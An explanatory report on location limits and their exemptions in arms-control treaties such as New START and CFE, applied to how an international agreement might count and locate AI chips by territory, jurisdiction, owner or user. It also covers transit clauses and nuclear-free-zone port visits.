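# Location Loopholes and Third-Country Hosting in International Compute Restrictions

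## What a location limit is and how exemptions enter it

A location limit is a rule on where a state may place weapons, materials or chips, or on the quantity allowed in one place. Arms-control treaties have contained such rules for decades. Researchers now discuss the same kind of rule for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), but as of December 2026 no agreement between states limits where AI chips may be located. The closest equivalents are US export controls, under which one government decides who may receive advanced chips, and a proposed agreement on superintelligence, which has been published in draft.

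Location limits almost always have exemptions, because missiles have to travel to repair shops, submarines cross oceans, and allies keep equipment on each other's soil. An exemption allows a restricted item in a place where the limit would otherwise forbid it. There is usually a good reason for an exemption, but a state that wants to get around the limit will study the exemptions first. How much damage an exemption can do depends on the hardware and on why the states wanted a limit.

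### Chips, data centres and units

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, which are buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Compute is the processing capacity these installed chips provide.

Training builds a model by running text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. For the largest models, this occupies many thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for its users. A single request occupies only a small group of chips, so a company can spread inference across many buildings and countries far more easily than training. Most AI chips can do both, so an inspector can't tell which one the chips in a hall are doing by counting them.

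US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840 (990 × 16). Another common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the compute of one H100. If H100e is calculated from TPP, 1,000 chips with a TPP of 7,920 each equal 500 H100e. Neither unit accounts for memory or the speed of the links between chips, so two data centres with the same H100e figure may differ quite a lot in what they can do.

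Chips also differ from weapons in that a customer can use them over a network without possessing them, usually by renting capacity in a data centre. This is called remote access. A laboratory that rents 10,000 chips on another continent can train much the same model as one that has them next door.

### Why a state might care where chips stand

One reason for a location limit is that it makes inspection easier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the point that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot check that others do the same. It studies rules on large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules, account for all the use of known data centres, and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre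 or a large scattered collection of chips. A location limit would help most with the last task. If large numbers of chips may be kept only at listed sites, a cluster anywhere else is a violation whatever it is computing, and nobody needs to examine the code.

A state might instead want denial, which means keeping a rival from getting capacity. Or two states might want to cap total capacity so that neither can race ahead, and track it by counting the H100e located in each country.

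An exemption affects each of these aims differently. A data centre in a third country that admits inspectors does little harm to a limit meant for inspection. But if the rival can rent that data centre, it defeats a limit meant for denial, even though no chips have crossed the rival's border. The effect on a cap depends on whose total the chips count towards.

That last problem requires distinguishing territory, ownership, jurisdiction and control, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. Suppose a French company buys 10,000 chips, installs them in a data centre in Kenya and rents them all to a laboratory in Japan. The chips are on Kenyan territory, and the French company owns them. Kenya has jurisdiction, the legal power to make and enforce rules, over the building and the staff, while France has it over the company and Japan has it over the laboratory. Control is practical power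 over the chips. The laboratory decides what they compute, and the people on site can cut the power. If an agreement capped "each party's chips" without a counting rule, which determines the state whose total includes a given chip, each of the three governments could claim that the chips counted towards another's cap.

A nuclear missile is usually located in the country that owns and commands it, and is subject to that country's law. An American missile in a silo in Montana, for example, is on American territory and under American law, and the US government owns and commands it. The exceptions in nuclear treaties deal with cases where location, legal jurisdiction, ownership and command are split between countries.

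### The location rules of New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is a convenient example because its location rules and most of their exceptions fit into two short articles. It covered land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. Article II (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010) limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. These ceilings applied to each party's own weapons, and Article IV separately governed where those weapons could be located.

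Under Article IV of New START, each party could base deployed ICBM launchers only at ICBM bases and deployed heavy bombers only at air bases. It could install deployed launchers for submarine missiles only on ballistic missile submarines. Parties could keep spare missiles at more kinds of sites: submarine bases, factories, test ranges, space launch sites, and facilities for loading, maintenance, repair, storage, and conversion or elimination. The parties declared their facilities in a shared database. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's commentary for the Senate, undeclared sites could not hold any treaty-limited items.

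The commentary also distinguishes a weapon's base from the place where it is "located", and most of the exceptions depend on that distinction. The base was the permanent facility that supported the weapon's routine operations, and the database assigned the weapon to that facility. The weapon could be temporarily "located" elsewhere. A visiting bomber appeared in the database twice, at its home base and at the airfield it was visiting, but only the home entry counted towards the ceilings.

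Some of the treaty's looseness was deliberate. A mobile launcher carrying a missile could leave its base for the field and go anywhere in the country, because both sides regarded missiles that could survive a first strike as stabilising. Elsewhere the drafters compensated for looseness by capping numbers. Inspectors had no access to test bombers, so the treaty limited each side to ten.

The simplest exception is for transit. Article IV confined spare missiles to declared facilities, so a missile on a train between the factory and the depot would otherwise have broken the treaty. Paragraph 4 therefore allowed spare missiles and empty mobile launchers to be in transit for up to 30 days at a time. The protocol defined transit narrowly, as a one-way movement from one facility to another, which ruled out round trips. Each missile carried a unique identifier, and a party had to report the resulting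 change in the database within five days. It also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the other side could watch with satellites. A launch canister, the sealed tube in which some missiles travel, counted as containing a missile once it left the plant that had loaded it, so a party could not pass off a loaded canister as empty.

The clause still had gaps. Article IV did not limit how many missiles could be in transit at once, and the 30-day limit applied to each trip, so a missile that made brief stops could in principle have spent most of a year in transit. These gaps probably mattered little, because the treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles anyway, and a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat. The treaty did limit the number of mobile launchers, and that limit still applied in transit because the exemption lifted only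 the location rule.

### Weapons abroad

Paragraph 11 of Article IV banned both parties from basing strategic weapons outside their national territory. The ban did not affect their rights to submarine passage, submarine visits to the ports of third states, or aircraft flights. Either party could also keep heavy bombers abroad temporarily if it gave notice.

These exceptions came from START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the US commentary on the treaty, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the clause on passage, flights and port visits ensured that a ban on foreign bases would not hamper the ordinary movements of submarines and aircraft. The bomber clause was included because heavy bombers also carry conventional weapons, and the United States wanted to remain free to station them abroad for a war against a third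 state. In exchange, a party had to inform the other side if it kept bombers abroad for more than 30 days running or had more than 30 abroad at once.

New START shortened the trigger for notice to 24 hours, but the notice contained little detail. For bombers outside national territory, the notification rules published by the U.S. Department of Defense required a region from a short list, with entries such as "Northern Europe" and "East Asia", while other items required a facility's name and coordinates. Article IV also set no maximum length for a "temporary" stay. Under START I, at least, neither party had a right to inspect bombers outside national territory, though the commentary leaves open that the parties might agree on a visit to a foreign airfield.

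So a bomber could sit for months at a foreign airfield that the other side could not identify from the notice or inspect. This was tolerable, again, because the bomber still counted toward its owner's total, so the owner gained no extra bomber by sending it away.

### What Article XIII preserved for British Trident

Article XIII barred each party from transferring strategic weapons to third parties and from taking on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty. The transfer ban did not apply to "patterns of cooperation" that already existed when the parties signed. The United States had one such pattern, with the United Kingdom.

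Britain's nuclear force consists of submarines armed with Trident II missiles, which the United States sells to it. According to the START I commentary, the United States insisted that it would keep selling and supporting the missiles, with the use of American test facilities, and would store all of Britain's non-deployed Trident missiles at King's Bay, Georgia. Britain could put any warheads it liked on its missiles without affecting the American warhead count, and British forces stayed outside the treaty. The US negotiators declared that they would accept no constraint on any of this, because Britain had a sovereign right to its own deterrent and the United States was committed to helping maintain it.

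Moscow's obvious worry was that the Americans could test a missile with too many warheads and claim it was British. In July 1990 the US chief negotiator answered that any missile launched from American soil would count as American, while launches from British submarines were a matter for Britain. The Soviet chief negotiator accepted this assurance, which in effect added a small territorial counting rule to a treaty that otherwise counted by owner.

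New START kept the exemption and required notice of each transfer of a submarine missile, with its number, type, date, location and unique identifier, but it didn't limit the number of transfers. According to the New START commentary, the United States has consistently held that the "pattern" means the maintenance of an independent British deterrent and is not tied to a particular weapon system, so the exemption would presumably have covered a successor to Trident too. This was the widest exception in the treaty, because a missile transferred to Britain no longer counted toward the American total or any other.

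Russia also had an arrangement to protect. It leases a missile test range at Leninsk in Kazakhstan, which was Soviet territory until the Soviet Union broke up. New START allowed Russia to send ICBMs there for test launches and report the movement within five days. The treaty database still listed each missile at the Russian facility it had left. Without naming Leninsk, the clause covered foreign test ranges that a party had used for ICBM launches between December 1994 and December 2009. Only Leninsk met that description, so neither side could use the clause to open another range. Russian negotiators sometimes denied that the arrangement was a pattern of cooperation under Article XIII, but they called it one in their closing statement. They were firm that Russia kept ownership and control of everything it sent there.

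### The treaty after February 2026

None of this is binding today. New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, and both sides made the required reductions by the 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the maximum it allowed. Inspections then broke down, and on 31 January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach after Moscow had allegedly refused to admit inspectors, according to the February 2024 edition of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation three weeks later.

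The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). President Donald Trump had rejected Putin's offer to keep observing the central limits. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that no negotiations on a successor were under way by December. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China had met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their joint declaration promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

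It would be hard to blame the rules on transit or visiting bombers for this, but the British exemption may have contributed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin set two conditions for returning to the treaty. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and he wanted arms-control talks to include Britain and France. The grievance over allied weapons was therefore at most part of the reason. Still, weapons that a treaty counts toward no one's limit can become a grievance decades after the negotiators agreed to ignore them.

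### The three exemptions

New START's lesson for AI hardware is that most of the treaty's exceptions relaxed the rules on where a weapon could be but still counted it toward its owner's total. A chip limit that counted only hardware on a party's own territory would lack that safeguard. If a state had a ceiling of one million H100e at home and its companies installed another 300,000 in a neighbouring country, the count would miss all 300,000, and the companies could use them remotely with very little disadvantage.

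Three exemptions matter for a location limit. One is a transit exemption, which leaves restricted items out of the limit while they are being moved. New START shows what such an exemption needs: a declared origin and destination, a maximum duration, and a way to identify the item being moved.

An exemption for overseas bases covers items that a state keeps outside its territory but under its control, whether on a leased site or aboard a ship. New START banned permanent foreign bases for strategic weapons but allowed temporary stays. For chips, the nearest equivalents are a military data centre on a foreign base and a data embassy. A data embassy is a data centre in one country to which another country's law or legal protection applies by agreement.

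Third-country hosting means placing restricted items in a state, called the host state, other than the one that owns or uses them. Examples are the British missiles in storage at King's Bay and the French company's data centre in Kenya. An overseas base also has a host state, so the two exemptions differ in who controls the site. The owner's government runs a base, while the host state or a company runs a hosting site. Leninsk is a borderline case because it is on Kazakh soil but Russia is in charge of the missiles, which may be why the Russian negotiators had such trouble describing it.

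## Choosing what the limit attaches to: territory, jurisdiction, owner or user

Whether third-country hosting weakens a limit depends mostly on which state each chip is counted under. A drafter can count a chip under the state where it is located, the state with jurisdiction over it, its owner's state or its user's state.

A hypothetical data centre in Johor, Malaysia, has a capacity of 20,000 H100e. A Singaporean firm owns and operates it, and a Chinese company rents all of its American-designed chips over the network. Suppose all four countries have joined an agreement that caps each party's total H100e. The wording of the cap determines whose total includes the data centre.

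| Counting rule | Clause | Whose total includes the 20,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Each party counts all AI chips in its territory. | Malaysia's |
| Jurisdiction | Each party counts all AI chips within its jurisdiction. | Malaysia's, and arguably that of each of the other three |
| Owner | Each party counts all AI chips that its government or its companies own, wherever the chips are. | Singapore's |
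| User | Each party counts all AI chips that its government or its companies use, wherever the chips are. | China's |

### Territory

The territorial clause covers every chip in the country, no matter who bought or rented it. It is the easiest of the four to apply because the government only has to know where the chips are and doesn't have to trace their owners through a chain of holding companies. The government can also send officials into the building without asking another state.

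But the clause does not count what a party's companies own or rent elsewhere. In Johor, the Chinese company can use 20,000 H100e without adding to China's total, and the chips count towards Malaysia's ceiling instead. A small state with a generous ceiling could rent out its unused allowance to a large state in this way. If Malaysia had not joined, the chips would not count towards any total. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, but location does not necessarily determine who uses the compute. A territorial count would leave China at 15% however much capacity Chinese companies rented abroad.

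### Jurisdiction

"Within its jurisdiction" is broader than "in its territory", though it may not be more precise. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe two principles on which a state may claim jurisdiction under international law. The territorial principle covers conduct that takes place on the state's territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle covers the state's citizens and companies, even when they act abroad.

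Malaysia has a claim to the Johor data centre through territory, Singapore through the owner and China through the tenant. The United States has no company in the building, but under its export rules it claims authority over American-designed chips even after they have left the country. If all four governments counted the chips, their combined total would be 80,000 H100e instead of 20,000. To apply the clause, officials would have to know where the chips are and which country each company belongs to, and the parties would still have to agree on whose claim prevails.

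The overlap may help with a duty to declare chips, because if two governments both have to report the same data centre, each can expose an omission by the other. But a numerical cap requires each chip to be counted against exactly one state.

### Jurisdiction in the MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely heavily on this word in their draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body that coordinates chip tracking and data centre inspections. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI substantially smarter than humans until researchers know how to make it safe.

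Under Article V, each party ensures that all "covered chip clusters" within its jurisdiction are in facilities that it has declared to the technical body and that inspectors can visit. A covered cluster is a set of chips with more than 16 H100e, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is low so that a banned training run would be impractically slow on a cluster small enough to go undeclared. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which a party has to report a training run, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the draft bans the run.

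Article II defines 20 terms but not jurisdiction, and the other articles don't settle its meaning. In Article I, parties promise to prevent dangerous development "within their borders and jurisdictions", which implies that jurisdiction extends beyond the border. Later paragraphs of Article V require each party to consolidate "all" covered clusters within 120 days and to submit a register of "their" clusters, without mentioning jurisdiction. Chips also form a cluster if they are networked to perform work together. So 10 H100e in Singapore and 10 in Johor that shared a job would be one covered cluster in two countries, and the draft has no rule on which country should declare it.

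The ambiguity matters most when a company from a party to the agreement operates abroad. Suppose an American company already runs 50,000 H100e in a country outside the agreement. If jurisdiction means territory, the United States has no duty to declare these chips, and the host has promised nothing. If jurisdiction also follows nationality, the United States must get them into a declared facility, but its promise does not oblige the host to admit inspectors. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves it to the country where a site is located to grant access for a surprise inspection. The United States could probably comply only by ordering the company to move the chips to a party's territory.

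The rules on transfers should limit the problem's growth by stopping most new hardware from reaching outsiders. Article VI presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties and denial for sales to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State". Article V also requires a party to give 14 days' notice before AI chips move, within a country or across a border, and the technical body has to approve the move. These rules do not address chips already abroad when the agreement enters into force.

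Article I adds a test of ownership. Only parties may "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The clause presumably covers parties and their companies, since Scher and colleagues state in their commentary that data centres can remain in private hands, although a literal reading would restrict ownership to governments. If Malaysia joined and Singapore did not, the Johor data centre would comply with Article V, because it is a declared facility in Malaysia, but would break Article I, because its owner comes from a non-party. The owner could probably avoid the breach by setting up a Malaysian subsidiary to hold the chips, and the presumption of approval would then apply to sales to that subsidiary.

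A drafter could fix most of this by replacing "within their jurisdiction" with two explicit duties. Each party would declare the clusters in its own territory and those its companies own or operate anywhere else. The second duty wouldn't get inspectors into a non-party state, but they would at least know what was there.

### Owner

The owner clause covers hardware that a party's companies have sent abroad, much as New START counted a bomber towards its owner's total wherever it was. But it does not cover hardware that those companies rent from foreign owners. The Johor chips therefore count towards Singapore's total, and the Chinese company can rent as many more as it likes without adding to China's.

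Owners can also change their nationality on paper. If the clause assigned chips by the nationality of the company named on the invoice, a Chinese group could buy them through a Singaporean subsidiary and have them count against Singapore's limit. The usual remedy is to go by where the parent company is headquartered, as US export controls already do. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever those subsidiaries operate.

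Somebody then has to identify the owners, which is easier from public information than one might expect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or about 78%, to the company that owned them. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres gave locations for only 15% of the chips. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of an owner rule, because the catalogue was limited to large, visible sites and a government with inspectors could locate far more chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, still had no known owner.

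Joint ownership is a harder problem, because more information doesn't solve it. Epoch AI notes that some of xAI's data centres are jointly owned and that Hyperion, which Meta is building, will be too. A company may also own a cluster outright but pledge it to lenders as collateral. An owner clause therefore needs rules for dividing shared chips, for example in proportion to each company's stake, and for counting chips after a lender takes possession of them. When an AI laboratory rents compute from a cloud company, Epoch AI's statistics attribute it to the cloud company as the owner.

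### The siting ratios of the AI Diffusion Rule

A government can also use ownership to control where companies build, and the United States wrote such a limit into its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule divided the world into 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones and a middle tier with everyone else, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* explains. The US government would approve chip exports to the middle tier up to a territorial cap for each country. Under a separate arrangement, called universal validated end user status, trusted companies from the low-risk group could place chips in middle-tier countries if they kept to certain ratios.

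Under the text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, a company with this status could not install more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the low-risk group, or more than 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company with this status also could not install more than 50% outside the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, also gives the 7% figure.

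An American company with 1,000,000 H100e would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and the other low-risk countries combined. It could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia. To use its whole allowance of 250,000 for the middle tier, it would have needed at least four countries there, because three countries at 7% each would hold only 210,000.

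Because these limits are shares, the permitted number of chips grows with the company. Once the company had reached 7% in Malaysia, it could have added another chip there for roughly every 13 it installed elsewhere. With ten million H100e, it could have placed 700,000 in Malaysia alone. A ratio is therefore a poor substitute for a cap, but the United States was not trying to cap anyone's total. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the government wanted the compute for training the largest models to be concentrated in the United States and trusted partner countries. It also infers that the government wanted to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could supply an alternative.

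The ratios applied to chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". A company could not improve its ratios by moving chips to a subsidiary, but chips it rented from an unrelated company did not count. If an American company took over the lease on the Johor data centre, the Singaporean firm would still own the 20,000 H100e, and the American company's share for Malaysia would not change.

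BIS covered part of this gap by restricting use. A company with trusted status needed permission to train the most advanced class of models outside the low-risk group, or to rent out capacity for such training to a customer headquartered outside it. It could still rent out capacity for inference. BIS had based its ratios on ownership, but it added a test of who the user was for training the most advanced models, the activity that worried it most.

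Companies would have had to report their own chips facility by facility every February and August, including chips that had broken down, moved or gone to a new buyer, and to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS tied the 50% limit to the two reporting dates, so an American company could apparently have exceeded it in between. Treaty drafters who borrow the limit should make it apply at all times.

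BIS never enforced any of this. It gave exporters 120 days to comply with the rule, but on 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The ratios nevertheless remained in the regulations, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still showed them in August 2026. In the meantime, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, noting that it "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The ratios are therefore a useful drafting model, but nobody knows how companies would have responded to them.

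### User

Of the four clauses, only the user clause clearly counts the Johor chips against China's limit. It covers remote access directly, so renting chips abroad gives a company no advantage over buying them at home. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the US rule of November 2026 uses a test of this kind, based on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

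The clause does not cover idle hardware. A state's companies could fill a data centre in a friendly country and leave it switched off, and its chips would not count towards any total until they were used. An agreement meant to prevent a sudden race would have to count those chips by owner or by territory.

The parties would also have to decide what counts as use. Suppose the Chinese company rents 80,000 H100e for three months and nothing for the rest of the year. Its annual average is 20,000 H100e, but it has had 80,000 for long enough to train a large model. An annual average would miss the kind of use that the parties are worried about, so the clause should refer to the largest amount that a company uses at any one time. If the Singaporean firm runs inference in Johor on requests from people in China, the firm is arguably the user and those people are just its customers. BIS had to draw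 a similar line in the Diffusion Rule, which left companies free to offer access to a finished model.

Above all, somebody has to know who the customers are. A customer may rent through a reseller or a subsidiary in a third country, and counting chips won't reveal either arrangement. The operator is usually best placed to identify the customer, but it may know only the reseller's name.

Published proposals would require much more information about the location of chips than about their users. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four that set numerical thresholds for an agreement and four that focus on verification methods. All include a registry of chip locations except a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button" on AI development. Only that proposal and one by Miotti and colleagues would make compute providers check their customers' identity. Of the eight,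 only the MIRI draft would restrict cloud access by non-parties.

Even this one entry seems generous. Scher and colleagues' notes on Article VI say that the draft does not, on its own, prevent non-parties from using chips in party states through the cloud, and they mention a ban only as something the parties could add. They reason that such chips would be in declared facilities, where inspectors would look for banned training whoever the tenant was. That is sensible for an agreement about what chips may do, but it would not work for one about how much compute each state may have, because a state could stay outside the agreement, own no chips, and rent whatever it wanted from the parties.

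### Reaching data centres through their operators

A party can apply an owner or user rule abroad only if some company there has to obey it. The operator is the obvious candidate, since it runs the machines and can cut off a customer. How far each government's rules would reach this way depends on where the operators come from, which Richardson and colleagues set out to measure.

Richardson and colleagues searched for data centre projects in 193 countries, leaving out the United States. For each country they put a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and followed up with Google and industry databases when it returned no clear results. They checked everything in the dataset by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud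 services from it. Most projects did not publish their number of chips, so they used the sum invested as a rough measure of compute.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

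American companies ran fewer than one project in five, but their projects were much larger than the rest. Their share of investment rises to about 75% if one excludes investment for which Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator. Outside China, Chinese companies operated only 6% of projects and 1% of investment.

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute. They add the 54% located in the United States to 48% of the remaining 46%. This estimate is rough because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that a few mostly American companies dominate, while the 48% comes from a sample that includes unbuilt projects. Public information about China is sparse, which probably inflates the American share. The search also ended in 2024, before much of the recent construction.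 But only very large errors would overturn the finding that the United States has far more of these connections than any other state.

This makes operators' nationality an awkward basis for an agreement between equals. The United States could give orders to companies that run data centres across much of the world, while China could do so in far fewer places. China would also have to trust American companies to report on their own customers, some of them Chinese. Host governments might object too, since many paid for local data centres to escape foreign control. A legal claim also does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues point out that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements, and they expect that the United States would have to negotiate with the host states.

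Customers could also switch operators. If American operators had to turn certain tenants away, those tenants would look for operators from countries without such a rule. The Johor data centre already has a Singaporean operator, which has no obligations to Washington or Beijing, so an agreement that worked through operators would cover the building only if Singapore joined. The United States would still have its export controls on the chips, which were American-designed in every AI project where Richardson and colleagues could identify them. Those controls would become less effective as other countries learned to make comparable chips, whereas a duty on operators would apply regardless of where the chips came from.

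## Writing an exemption for transit

Chips have to travel, whichever state they count towards. A new AI chip often leaves a factory in Taiwan, goes into a server in a second country and ends up in a data centre in a third. If an agreement allowed chips only in declared data centres, the first delivery would break it. Chips also move later for repairs, upgrades and resale. States outside a regional agreement also have rights of passage by sea that the agreement can't simply cancel. So nearly every location limit exempts movement in some form.

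A transit clause has to specify what counts as a journey, how long it may last, who must be notified, and whether anyone may use the item on the way. New START settled most of this for missiles by allowing one-way trips of up to 30 days between declared facilities. Other agreements have different rules, and in some, negotiators deliberately left the difficult parts open.

### Tanks crossing Europe

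The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990. It capped tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 tanks in that area. Article III counts all such equipment in the area, with seven exceptions. The last exempts equipment that crosses the area from a place outside it to a final destination outside it, and stays no longer than "a total of seven days" (FCDO, 1993).

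This is a narrow definition of a journey. American tanks that landed at Rotterdam on their way to the Gulf would have qualified, but tanks that landed there for an exercise in Germany would not, because their journey ended inside the area. Because of the word "total", a tank that spent four days in Belgium and four in Italy would have exceeded the limit, whereas under New START the time limit restarted with each trip.

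All seven exceptions also had to be consistent with a state's "normal practices", which should have ruled out a sudden large increase in tanks in transit. But the procedure for challenging such an increase was slow. For exempt equipment that states had to report, a state had to explain an unusually high number only if it had declared one in more than two consecutive annual exchanges and another party asked.

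The transit exemption probably weakened the treaty very little, because seven days is a short time to assemble an army and the equipment then had to leave. It let the United States send equipment to the Middle East through European ports without using up NATO's allowance.

Article III also contained a much looser exception for equipment awaiting export or being refurbished for it, with no maximum wait. A state could keep such equipment away from its declared military sites, or at up to ten of them if it had given notice the year before and the equipment was distinguishable from the rest. For a state that wanted to hide tanks, a long wait for a foreign buyer would have been a better pretext than a seven-day crossing. For a state that wants to hide chips, storage in a distributor's warehouse would likewise probably be a better pretext than transit.

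Article V capped the size of temporary deployments instead of setting a time limit. In the flank regions, which ran from Norway to the Caucasus, each alliance could temporarily deploy up to 459 tanks above its normal ceiling, with at most 153 in any one country. Both the sender and the host had to notify the other parties by the start of the deployment, and again within 30 days of withdrawal. The article doesn't define "temporarily", but even a long deployment could not exceed 459 extra tanks.

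Far more equipment escaped the treaty's limits by being outside its boundary than could have escaped through transit. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where they did not count. Russia left the treaty in 2023 and the NATO members then suspended it, so these clauses are now useful mainly as models.

### Nuclear-armed ships in Latin America and the South Pacific

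Tanks in transit belonged to parties that had accepted the limit. Transit is a harder problem for nuclear-weapon-free zones because the weapons passing through them belong to states outside the zone.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) prohibits the storage, installation and deployment of nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, but it does not mention transit. The commission that prepared the treaty recorded its view that each state could grant or refuse passage case by case. All five nuclear powers later ratified a protocol promising to respect the zone, but they disagreed about passage. The United States endorsed the commission's reading. The Soviet Union declared that permitting transit in any form would contradict the treaty's aims, and China promised not to send nuclear-armed ships or aircraft through the region.

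The South Pacific treaty of 1985 is more explicit. Article 5, as given in NTI's *South Pacific Nuclear-Free Zone (Treaty of Rarotonga)* (1985), obliges each party to prevent the stationing of nuclear explosive devices in its territory. "Stationing" includes storage, deployment and transport on land or inland waters. The article also lets each party decide whether to allow visits by foreign ships and aircraft, flights through its airspace, and navigation in its waters beyond existing rights of passage. Australia would therefore break the treaty if it let a lorry carry a warhead from one town to another, but it could let a foreign destroyer bring the same warhead into Sydney Harbour. The treaty sets no maximum length for a visit.

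Australia and New Zealand used this freedom in opposite ways. The Australian Government's *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty No. 140, 1986* (1986), the act that put the treaty into Australian law, prohibits stationing and deals with foreign ships and aircraft in separate sections. Australia kept receiving American warships even though the United States would not confirm or deny that they carried nuclear weapons. New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan in February 1985 because of that refusal. The New Zealand Government's *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* (1987) then set up a stricter national zone, under which the prime minister may approve a warship's visit only if satisfied that the ship carries no nuclear weapons. By then the United States had suspended its security obligations to New Zealand.

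According to a paper the United Nations (1995) circulated at that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, Rarotonga leaves each party's right to decide on visits intact. Defenders of the exemption can point out that a ban on visits would probably have kept Australia, the largest state in the zone, out of the treaty. But the exemption also meant that nuclear weapons could be present in the "nuclear-free" zone, at times without anyone but their owner knowing. Vanuatu found this too weak and did not sign for a decade.

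Discretion of this kind would work poorly for chips. A warship stays under its navy's control when it visits a permissive port, but a crate of chips can change hands there and disappear. If each party set its own rules for chips in transit, smugglers would route shipments through the most permissive party, and the other parties' stricter rules would do little to stop them.

### Port calls in Japan

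Japan shows what can happen when two sides understand a key word in a location limit differently. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into the country. Most Japanese thought "introduction" included weapons aboard a visiting ship, while the United States took it to mean placing weapons on Japanese soil.

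The difference predated Sato's announcement. When the two countries revised their security treaty in 1960, the United States promised to consult Japan before making major changes to its forces' equipment there. The Japanese government told the public that this promise covered nuclear weapons, but a secret record from the negotiations exempted existing procedures for American ships entering Japanese ports from this requirement. In April 1963 the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, explained the narrower meaning of "introduce" to Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira, who did not object.

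Japanese governments nevertheless told parliament for decades that no nuclear-armed ship had called, on the grounds that the United States had never asked for a consultation. Reischauer said publicly in 1981 that such ships had called with Japan's consent, and the government denied it. A panel appointed by the foreign ministry finally concluded in 2010 that a tacit agreement had existed. American ships used the exemption in the meantime. In December 1965 the carrier USS Ticonderoga, on its way to the Japanese port of Yokosuka, lost an aircraft carrying a hydrogen bomb near the Ryukyu Islands.

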